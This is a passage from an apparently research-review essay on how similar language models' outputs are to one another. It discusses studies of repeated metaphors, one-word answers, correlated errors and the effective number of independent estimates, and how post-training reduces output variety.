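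The cause of the similarity affects how long it would last. If it comes from shared data, models could grow apart as developers train them on private records or on the results of their own experiments. If it comes from the world, models with no data in common should still converge. AlphaZero is close to a test of this, because it learned without human games and still valued the chess pieces much as textbooks do. But AlphaZero dealt only with the rules of chess, which are the same for human players. A language model and a person have much less in common, since the model has only read about most of the things the person has seen and touched.

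## The Artificial Hivemind study and its re-examination

Two models could represent the world in the same way and still write different things about it. Researchers can check whether they do by giving many models a request with many good answers and comparing the responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind* and concluded that models repeat both themselves and one another.

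The researchers started with about 37,000 messages that people had sent to GPT-4. A newer model, GPT-4o, classed some 26,000 of them as open-ended, such as requests for a motto or a product description. The researchers chose 100 of these and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. When 25 people compared pairs of responses to such requests, they often disagreed about which was better, so the requests seem to leave room for variety.

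The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers gave it to the 25 models 50 times each and plotted the 1,250 responses in two dimensions. They saw "just two primary clusters", a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

### Repetition within and between models

To measure repetition, Jiang and colleagues converted every response into an embedding and compared the embeddings *x* and *y* of two responses by their cosine similarity:

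$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But in 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to a single request had an average score above 0.8.

Switching to another model added only a little variety. Average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in China and the United States, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

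The researchers also pooled all 1,250 responses to each request, picked the 50 most alike, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own style, all 50 would have come from one model.

These models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose unlikely ones. Jiang and colleagues also tried a higher temperature with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Even then, 61% of pairs of responses from the same model scored above 0.8. The researchers concluded that a general solution would require developers to change how they train the models.

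### One river rather than two clusters

A year later, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, including love, silence and food, and collected 50 responses per model on each topic, 9,000 in total.

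Their plots showed about six clusters for time and more than two for every topic. The plots were also a poor guide to the data, because two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance in the embeddings, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110. Three clustering methods that didn't rely on the plots found between 4 and 52 groups, depending on the method and the topic. These results are good evidence against two clusters, but the range is too wide to establish any other number.

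In a more direct test that avoided embeddings, Claude Fable 5, a language model, identified what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some responses offered a choice of several metaphors. Of the 617 responses that offered only one, 85.1% used the river.

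Schaeffer and colleagues summarised the variety with an effective number of metaphors,

$$n = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of metaphor *i*. Two equally common metaphors give 2, and ten give 10. The 617 responses gave 1.86, because one metaphor dominated and many rare ones shared the rest. So these responses were even less varied than two clusters of equal size would have been.

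Jiang and colleagues had privately shared responses from 43 of their models. The river metaphor was even more common in these, at 90.2%, while weaving accounted for 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, mainly because the second cluster barely existed. The critics don't dispute that the responses concentrate on one metaphor, but they argue that the rare metaphors matter because they show that models can already produce alternatives.

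Choosing time as the topic also favoured the original claim. Of the 12 topics, time produced the least variety within each model and the third least when the critics pooled all the models.

### How similar two different ideas look

The critics' more general objection is that any two sensible responses to the same request share a language, a subject and usually a format, so their similarity scores will be much higher than those of responses to unrelated requests. This would be true of people's responses too. A fairer comparison is between responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

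Schaeffer and colleagues identified pairs of original responses that had nothing in common but the request, once by clustering the embeddings and once by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence, compared with 61% of the original same-model pairs, even with min-p sampling. So about a third to a half of that 61% would be expected even if the responses shared only the request.

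The 50 most similar responses came from eight models. If it made no difference which model had written a response, 50 random responses would come from about 22 of the 25 models, so a count of eight means the responses were partly separated by model. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 different people.

Jiang and colleagues worried that models would narrow human expression, but they didn't collect human responses to the same requests, which is the largest gap in the original study. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so models that favour this metaphor might just be repeating what people usually say. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

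They also tested the claim that the solution must come from training. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling images, or asking it to avoid what most models would write, made the embeddings of its responses much more spread out. Among responses whose idea the labelling model could identify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Changing the instructions clearly changes the wording, but it may change the ideas less.

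Several of the original findings held up. The newer models' responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result, so by this measure individual models do repeat themselves. These responses were still more similar than pairs with different ideas, and one metaphor still dominated. The two clusters and the claim that only training can help did not hold up. It was still unknown whether models are less varied than people.

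Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the contrast between river and weaver might oversimplify, and that embeddings might miss some kinds of creative variation.

### One word from 105 models

One-word answers avoid the problem of measuring similarity, because two answers are either the same word or not. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on in one word. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 questions. By October the census covered 105 models and 96 questions, with eight answers per model to nearly every question.

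For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak", although there are hundreds of familiar trees. "Hammer" made up 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the most common answer accounted for 58%. When Parikh just told the models to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Oak still led with 95% when the one-word limit was removed, so the limit didn't cause the agreement. The models also weren't simply favouring common words. A program that chose among the same answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text would have given the leading answer 12% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the models.

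Parikh scored each answer *a* by how surprising it was given the answers of all the other models:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{F + V}$$

Here count(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, *F* is the total number of answers they gave, and *V* is the number of different answers. An answer that makes up about half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up about an eighth scores 3 bits. The average score ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

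A high score doesn't always reflect originality. Some of Phi-4's unusual answers were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather, and its score fell by 2 bits when Parikh turned off the random choice of tokens. Claude Fable 5's unusual answers were more consistent. It named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese. Letting models reason first made them more alike. Of 25 models with optional reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it switched on.

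When models avoided the most common answer, they mostly gave the same one or two alternatives. For the question about condiments, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Asking the 44 models in the earlier version for an unusual fruit moved them away from "apple", but they answered "durian" 44% of the time and "rambutan" 34%.

The census also compares the models with American undergraduates, who listed examples of various categories in a 2004 survey. The students' first answers were less concentrated than the models' in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the top answer made up 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. In the 14 categories with full data, the effective number of answers per category was 8.9 for the students and 2.2 for the models, with one vote per model.

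The comparison isn't exact because the students wrote long lists while the models gave single words. The students were also a narrow group; two-thirds of them named the United States when asked for countries, while models named it twice in 820 answers. People from many countries would presumably give more varied answers, making the difference from models larger.

In those 14 categories, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had also chosen. The models differ from people here by choosing from a narrower range of human answers. This is evidence of low variety among AI systems, but not a reason to raise *d*, the non-human fraction of machine work.

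### Thirteen languages and a human baseline

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models with people on longer answers. They took 30 prompts in each of 13 languages from an open collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human answers, and the researchers collected 50 more from each of 23 open models, for a total of 448,500 model responses.

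| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since both involve different respondents. They differ by 0.093, less than half the difference between the first row and the last. Asking several models therefore gives more variety than asking one model several times, but less than asking several people.

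Pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people in all of the 13 languages except Basque, which was also one of the languages the models translated into worst. In general, the models that handled a language better wrote less varied text in it. Some of the apparent variety came from the smallest models, which sometimes wrote gibberish in languages other than English, lowering their similarity scores.

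The models' responses were about four times as long as people's, and length can affect similarity. So Davey and colleagues also compared short sequences of letters, using only the first 500 characters of each response. By this measure, a model was still about twice as similar to itself as two people were to each other. They didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models, so the evidence for that comparison is weaker. Three human answers per prompt is also a small sample, and ten of the 13 languages are European. But the study provides some of the human baseline that Jiang and colleagues lacked, and it found that the models' responses were less varied than people's.

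### The same wrong answer

Two models choosing the same metaphor does little harm, but a shared mistake matters more, especially when someone uses one model to check the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

One of their datasets had 71 models and questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

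This could mean that models become more alike as they improve. But accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes may be on questions with one very tempting wrong option or an incorrect official answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were too rare to explain most of the agreement.

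Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the other 36 models to estimate how often any given pair would make the same mistake by chance. Their score is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

so if two models share a mistake in 30% of the relevant cases and chance predicts 20%, κ is 0.125. The average was about 0.14. Models therefore share more mistakes than difficult questions alone would produce, though by a smaller margin than the raw agreement rates suggest.

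Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs would share fewer mistakes. They compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended requests, as one compresses a computer file. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. With *C* for compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

$$\text{NCD}(x, y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x), C(y))}{\max(C(x), C(y))}$$

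Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together have a distance of 50 / 120, or 0.42. After the researchers removed the part of this distance due to which characters the models used, κ fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. The link between compression distance and shared mistakes was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after accounting for meaning and ability, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Two models that word the same idea differently may therefore be better at checking each other than the similarity of their answers suggests.

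Kim and colleagues simulated one practical effect of shared judgement. In their simulation, 20 firms each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms ranked people independently, an applicant would have a $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none.

### A billion copies and ten independent estimates

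Copies of one model differ only in their contexts, so if a thousand instances receive the same text, each draws its answer from the same probabilities. Asking each of them once is no different from asking one of them a thousand times and clearing its context after each answer.

Every instance's work counts toward the machine share *m*. A billion instances writing a billion different programs do a billion pieces of work. But someone who wants a second opinion needs to know how many instances are independent.

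Suppose *N* instances estimate the cost of a bridge. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error adds up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, and divides by $N^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + (N - 1)\rho\right)$$

The average of *n* independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2 / n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

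$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

| Instances | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a billion instances are equivalent to about ten independent estimates, and a hundred instances are already equivalent to about nine. For a billion instances to be equivalent to a million independent estimates, ρ would have to be about one in a million.

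The figure of 0.1 is an assumption. Agreement on wrong answers can't be converted into ρ, because it leaves out the questions that one or both models got right. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation between errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, it was about 0.65. At that correlation, any number of models would be worth at most about 1.5 independent estimates. But the figure is probably too high, because the study counted any difference from a human rating as an error. When the human rating was wrong, all the models would seem to be wrong in the same direction.

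Using several models helps up to a point. Suppose ρ is 0.5 between copies of one model and 0.2 between models from different companies. Any number of copies of one model is then worth at most 2 independent estimates. Unlimited copies of each of ten models from different companies are worth 1 / (0.2 + 0.3/10), or about 4.3, and adding more such models can't raise the total above 5.

The same formula applies to people. If the errors of any two people had a correlation of 0.1, the estimates of all humanity would also be worth only ten independent ones. People's errors surely aren't independent either, because people share textbooks, newspapers and fashions. The results on metaphors and single words suggest that the correlation is lower for people than for models, but those tasks have no correct answer, and none of the studies compares the errors of people and models on the same estimates.

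### Independence and styles of reasoning

The effective number measures how much averaging helps, not how many styles of reasoning there are. If a thousand children add up a column of figures by the schoolbook method and each makes random slips, ρ is close to zero and the effective number is close to a thousand, although they all use one style. But an engineer and an economist might estimate the cost of a bridge by different methods and both be wrong because they used the same wrong price for steel. An effective number of ten could therefore come from one style of reasoning or from more than ten.

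The instances at work in the world also won't all receive the same text. One may have spent a week on a company's accounts and another on a hospital's records, so they will know different things and may make different mistakes. Suppose each instance's error has a part that comes from the model, with variance $s^2$, and an independent part that comes from its own context, with variance $c^2$. Then

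$$\rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + c^2}$$

If the part from context has nine times the variance of the part from the model, ρ is 0.1. But averaging removes only the part from context, so the variance of the average cannot fall below $s^2$. Adding random noise to every instance would lower ρ and raise the effective number without making the average more accurate. A different context helps only if it corrects something the model would otherwise get wrong, for example by giving the instance the real price of steel.

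It isn't clear how often this happens. The poet's instructions changed the wording of metaphors more clearly than the ideas, and most models named durian or rambutan when asked for an unusual fruit. These prompts are small changes compared with a week of work on different documents. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing whole configurations, including each agent's instructions, memory and tools, but they tested models without memory or tools.

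Giving instances different tasks avoids the need to average, but the shared part of the error remains. If a model is wrong about how a certain pump fails, ten thousand instances, each designing a different factory, may all include that mistake in their designs.

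## Where variety is lost in training

If language models repeat themselves and one another because of how developers train them today, a different method could restore the variety. But if the repetition comes from the tasks or from the text the models all learn from, a new method may change little. Researchers can start to separate these causes by studying open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training.

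Post-training usually has three stages: imitation of example answers (supervised fine-tuning), preference training and reinforcement learning. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three training routes that start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model in Olmo 3, a family of open models. The first produces a reasoning model and begins by training the base model to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The second produces an assistant by taking the reasoning model after its imitation stage and training it on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The third skips imitation and preference training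 and goes straight to reinforcement learning.

The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks. They measured variety as the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the answers' embeddings. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Reasoning model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
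| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

The assistant's smaller loss from imitation is surprising because it started from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety. Further imitation, using more varied examples, restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of sources, though they note that retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own. So imitation doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than the answers they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

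Some researchers blame preference training instead. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and preference training removed it. After training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions got answers that all had the same meaning. The Olmo results suggest why studies disagree about which stage reduces variety. Preference training lowered the assistant's variety by 23 points, but lowered it by only 4 in the reasoning model, which had little left.

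The models lost much more variety in meaning than in wording. In story writing, the reasoning model's vocabulary became more varied, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Another language model, used as a judge, still chose the trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reader who wants one story is better off with the trained model, and only someone who reads several would notice the lost variety.

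### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety was worthless. A base model that gets half of its answers wrong can be wrong in many ways, and training that removes the mistakes makes the answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements.

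The programming figure may be too low. Embeddings of whole programs can miss differences in structure, and when the researchers compared structure directly, the reasoning model's correct programs looked fairly uniform.

Narrowing also makes repeated attempts less useful. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time with one attempt, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised this by 24 percentage points, to 80%. The reasoning model was right 93% of the time with one attempt, but taking the most common of 16 answers added only 0.4 points because its answers were nearly always the same. Its single attempts were still much more accurate than the base model's most common answers, so developers have good reason to accept less variety.

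The models that went straight to reinforcement learning show the same trade-off, keeping most of their variety but solving only 50% to 61% of these problems on the first attempt. Variety also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

Stopping the Olmo reasoning model from writing a chain of thought made it less accurate but didn't bring the variety back. By contrast, most models in the one-word census gave less conventional answers with reasoning switched off. But the census tested models that offer both settings, while the Olmo model had learned to answer only after reasoning. The census also measured how much models differ from one another, not how often each repeats itself.

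### What the base model already preferred

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn to converge in pretraining, and that later stages only reveal or magnify that convergence. Using the 100 open-ended requests from the Hivemind study, they measured the average similarity between 50 answers from the same model after each training stage.

| Model | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
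|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers were already very similar after imitation and that later stages made them only modestly more so. This fits the Olmo models but not the Tülu models, for which preference training removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers. The smaller Tülu model's score of 0.706 after imitation is also about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs of answers that express different ideas, so it is weak evidence that the model had already converged.

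Their experiments on metaphors are more convincing. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples. These included 30 metaphors to show the format, none of them about the five topics they would test. On average, the model's most common comparison still accounted for 39% of its metaphors on a topic.

Fortier and colleagues then added one example per topic that used the model's favourite comparison, such as time as a river, and the average rose to 69%. In a separate run they added comparisons with food instead, such as time as a sandwich, and the model never used them. They conclude that imitation can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one. Their own results show that this is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor after seeing it five to seven times. Real training sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat a phrase that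 often.

Base models can also converge without any fine-tuning. When the researchers asked Llama's base model to complete a plain sentence about time, it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put an assistant-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", before the sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. The base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 mostly compared it to a thief instead.

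The base model therefore contains both varied and conventional ways of answering, and the context determines which it uses. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training makes it favor the assistant. But recent pretraining data may include text written by earlier assistants, which Fortier and colleagues suggest is one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. If so, some behavior that appears to come from pretraining began in the later training of older models.

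### The favourite and its lead

The two studies disagree about the cause partly because they measure different things, so both can be right. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety each stage removed, and found that the amount depended on the examples. Fortier and colleagues mostly asked which answer the final model favours, and found that the base model often favoured the same one.

Parikh tested both in the one-word census by adding open models from each stage of training. In the largest Olmo model, 23% of the base model's answers matched the most common answer from the 105 models in the main census. That share rose to 54% after imitation and hardly changed afterwards. Some of the rise came from learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also measured the probabilities that each base model gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the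 census's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Imitation didn't raise that percentage, but in the largest model it gave the leading answer more of the probability.

In many cases, then, a model's favourite answer is already the most common one after pretraining, and later training makes it more common. In one exception, the same model's base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts when asked to pick a word, but it did so 14% of the time after imitation training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes research that traced one model's stock story, about a man named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

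This disagreement affects how developers might restore variety. Fortier and colleagues doubt that changes after pretraining will be enough. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using examples from more sources, but they found that the two main training routes they studied ended with almost equally little variety. They expect better data to slow the loss, but they expect developers will have to change the training objective to reduce how much variety is lost in the end.

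### Why preference training narrows the answers

The usual objective for preference training has a mathematical solution that shows when it narrows a model. Comparisons between answers provide a reward *r*(*y*) for each answer *y*. Training then looks for probabilities π(*y*) that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model's probabilities, $\pi_0(y)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

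The second sum is zero when the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. β sets the weight of this sum, so a large β keeps the model close to that point.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. The derivative must therefore be the same number, λ, for every answer:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

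Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. If β is 0.1, the better answer becomes about 2.7 ($e$) times as likely as the other. If β is 0.02, it becomes about 148 ($e^5$) times as likely.

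Suppose a model has ten equally likely metaphors for time, and raters score one of them 0.1 higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, that metaphor's share rises from 10% to 23%, and the effective number of metaphors falls only from 10 to 9.3. At β = 0.02, the same scores raise its share to 94% and reduce the effective number to 1.4.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that keeping a model close to its starting point prevents collapse, because no answer that was possible at first ends up with a probability of exactly zero. That is correct, but an answer that is 148 times less likely than another appears less than once in a hundred attempts, so a user would probably never see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and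 that the β term opposes it. Without the β term, the best solution uses only the answers with the highest reward.

However, if two answers have equal rewards, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Preference training would therefore preserve a model's range of equally good metaphors if raters liked them all equally.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

Raters probably don't like them all equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically favour familiar text and that this is a central cause of the loss of variety. They base the idea on cognitive psychology and report checking it against human preference data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tend to favour the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Collecting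 more ratings doesn't solve this, because a reward that perfectly matched the raters' opinions would include their preference for familiar text.

To see how much a small bias could matter, suppose the reward is an answer's quality *q*(*y*) plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

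If a river metaphor starts out ten times as likely as a thief metaphor and the two are equally good, the river becomes 100 times as likely when α equals β, and 1,000 times as likely when α is twice β.

Raters may prefer text that a base model finds likely because it is clearer, rather than because it is familiar. Comparing only equally correct answers doesn't rule this out. The effect on variety is much the same either way, but a developer who tried to remove the bias might also make the writing worse.

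Raters' taste also can't directly explain the losses of variety that come before preference training, which include nearly all of the Olmo reasoning model's losses. It could explain some of them indirectly, because the Olmo models were trained to imitate text from other companies' models, and raters' taste may have shaped those models during their own preference training.

Raters' preference for familiar text also pulls models towards what people already write. This should make the models' answers look more human, but it has only a weak effect on *d*, the non-human fraction of machine work, because raters compare answers without seeing the procedure that produced them.

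### Ways to get variety back

The easiest way to get more variety from a model is to ask for it. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with a probability for each, which requires no further training. But the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with asking only for all the answers the model could give. On simple questions with up to 100 possible answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them with the plain request and 87.2% when it also gave probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

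A list helps because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. Separate instances can't see each other's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that a trained model can often describe a reasonable spread of answers but fails to produce that spread when asked the same question many times. A thousand instances might each be able to list ten things people compare time to, and nearly all of them might still write about a river. To use the wider range, a program would have to collect the list once and assign different answers to different instances. Asking for a list also means the user pays for a longer reply and has to decide which answers are good.

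Changing the training objective could avoid this loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's probability of giving that answer. If two correct answers each earn 1, and the model gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the adjusted rewards are about 1.1 and 10. Training then favours the rarer answer until the two are equally common. In general, each answer's frequency becomes proportional to its original reward.

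Training a model to produce answers in proportion to their rewards works well when wrong answers earn zero, but it could make the output worse when quality is a matter of degree. Suppose one answer earns 1 and 99 mediocre ones earn 0.5 each. The mediocre answers would then make up 98% of the output. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to answers below some standard, but would then have to choose the standard.

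Other methods aim to let the user choose what kind of answer the model gives. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to associate explicit tokens with different kinds of answer, so that the user can switch kinds by changing the token. *PRISM* (2026) builds in a similar control before reinforcement learning and reports that it preserves variety in mathematics and programming. Preserving variety could also make the model more capable, since reinforcement learning can reward a better method only if the model tries it.

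Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that more variety is better only for some tasks. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water ten times should get the same answer every time.

### Pressures towards sameness

Even with better training objectives, models would still start from shared text. The base models of Llama, Olmo and Qwen all compared doubt most often to a shadow and language most often to a bridge, although their most common comparisons for time, nostalgia and hope differed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared models that began training from different random numbers. The models' predictions first became more alike, then less alike. The larger models' predictions later became more alike again, but the smaller models' never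 did. Random differences at the start are therefore unlikely to provide much lasting variety among large models trained on the same data.

Training on other models' outputs also tends to reduce variety. The independent researcher gwern argued in an online comment that models converge partly because they approach the same right answers and partly because they learn from one another's text. Rare answers are the easiest to lose. If an answer makes up 0.1% of one model's output and the next model learns from 1,000 samples, the chance that none of them contains it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it is missing, later models in the chain can recover it only from another source.

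But learning from models doesn't always lead to sameness. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that descend from the same base model and both learned partly from machine-written reasoning. The earlier one, V3-0324, gave the same answer all eight times it was asked in 35 of 96 categories, while the later one, V3.2, did so in only 7. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. What developers do after pretraining can make a large difference.

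Having only a few developers might also reduce variety, since every instance of a popular model shares its habits. This is mostly conjecture. The census covers models from more than twenty developers, and they already agree on "oak", so the number of developers may matter less than their shared data and methods. Smaller and more unusual models gave more varied answers. In a typical category, the top answer made up 56% of their answers on average, compared with 64% for models from the major companies. If most instances come from the major companies, the answers people receive could be less varied than the census suggests.

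### Pressures towards variety

Training models for specialised work could make them reason differently from one another. The Olmo models trained with different rewards kept different amounts of variety, and Parikh found that models from the same family share particular rare answers. Neither result shows that a model trained for law would reason differently from one trained for chemistry, so the claim is still conjecture.

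The case for private data is similar. Fortier and colleagues showed that a few repeated examples can teach a model a comparison it would never have made otherwise, and a company's private records could presumably teach a model that company's methods in the same way. But none of these studies compared models trained on different companies' records.

Separate memories might matter more, because an instance can acquire one without any training. It is plausible but unproven that long memories would produce lasting differences, and the evidence so far comes from short prompts. When Fortier and colleagues showed Llama's base model three common metaphors before asking for one about time, 82% of its answers compared time to a river. After three less conventional examples, 27% did, and the rest included 26 other comparisons. Post-trained models may respond less to context than base models do, and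 a month of an agent's notes is very different from three metaphors.

Demand for independent judgement is the most speculative of these pressures. A bank that uses one model to check another has a reason to pay for models that make different mistakes. But most customers want one good answer and may prefer a familiar one, as raters do. Sameness mainly harms people who compare many answers, or everyone at once when a shared mistake spreads. Developers may therefore make models less independent than would be useful, unless large buyers or regulators start to measure independence.

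### How much depends on current methods

These results describe the training methods of 2025 and 2026, and the machines that end up doing most thinking may learn in other ways. This matters for how far a model's favourite answer leads the others, because the size of that lead depends on the training. The Olmo models lost between 7% and 66% of their variety depending on how they were trained, and two models built from the same DeepSeek base differed widely. A developer who wanted a less repetitive model could probably make one, with some trade-off.

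The objection is weaker when applied to models' favourite answers. Base models often prefer the same answer before anyone has trained them to be assistants, and any method that starts with the same human text will probably inherit many of those preferences. The objection is weaker still for problems with checkable answers, because no training method can add many correct ways to solve a problem that has only a few. Among correct answers to such problems, the Olmo base model produced the equivalent of only 1.7 different answers per problem, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the trained models.

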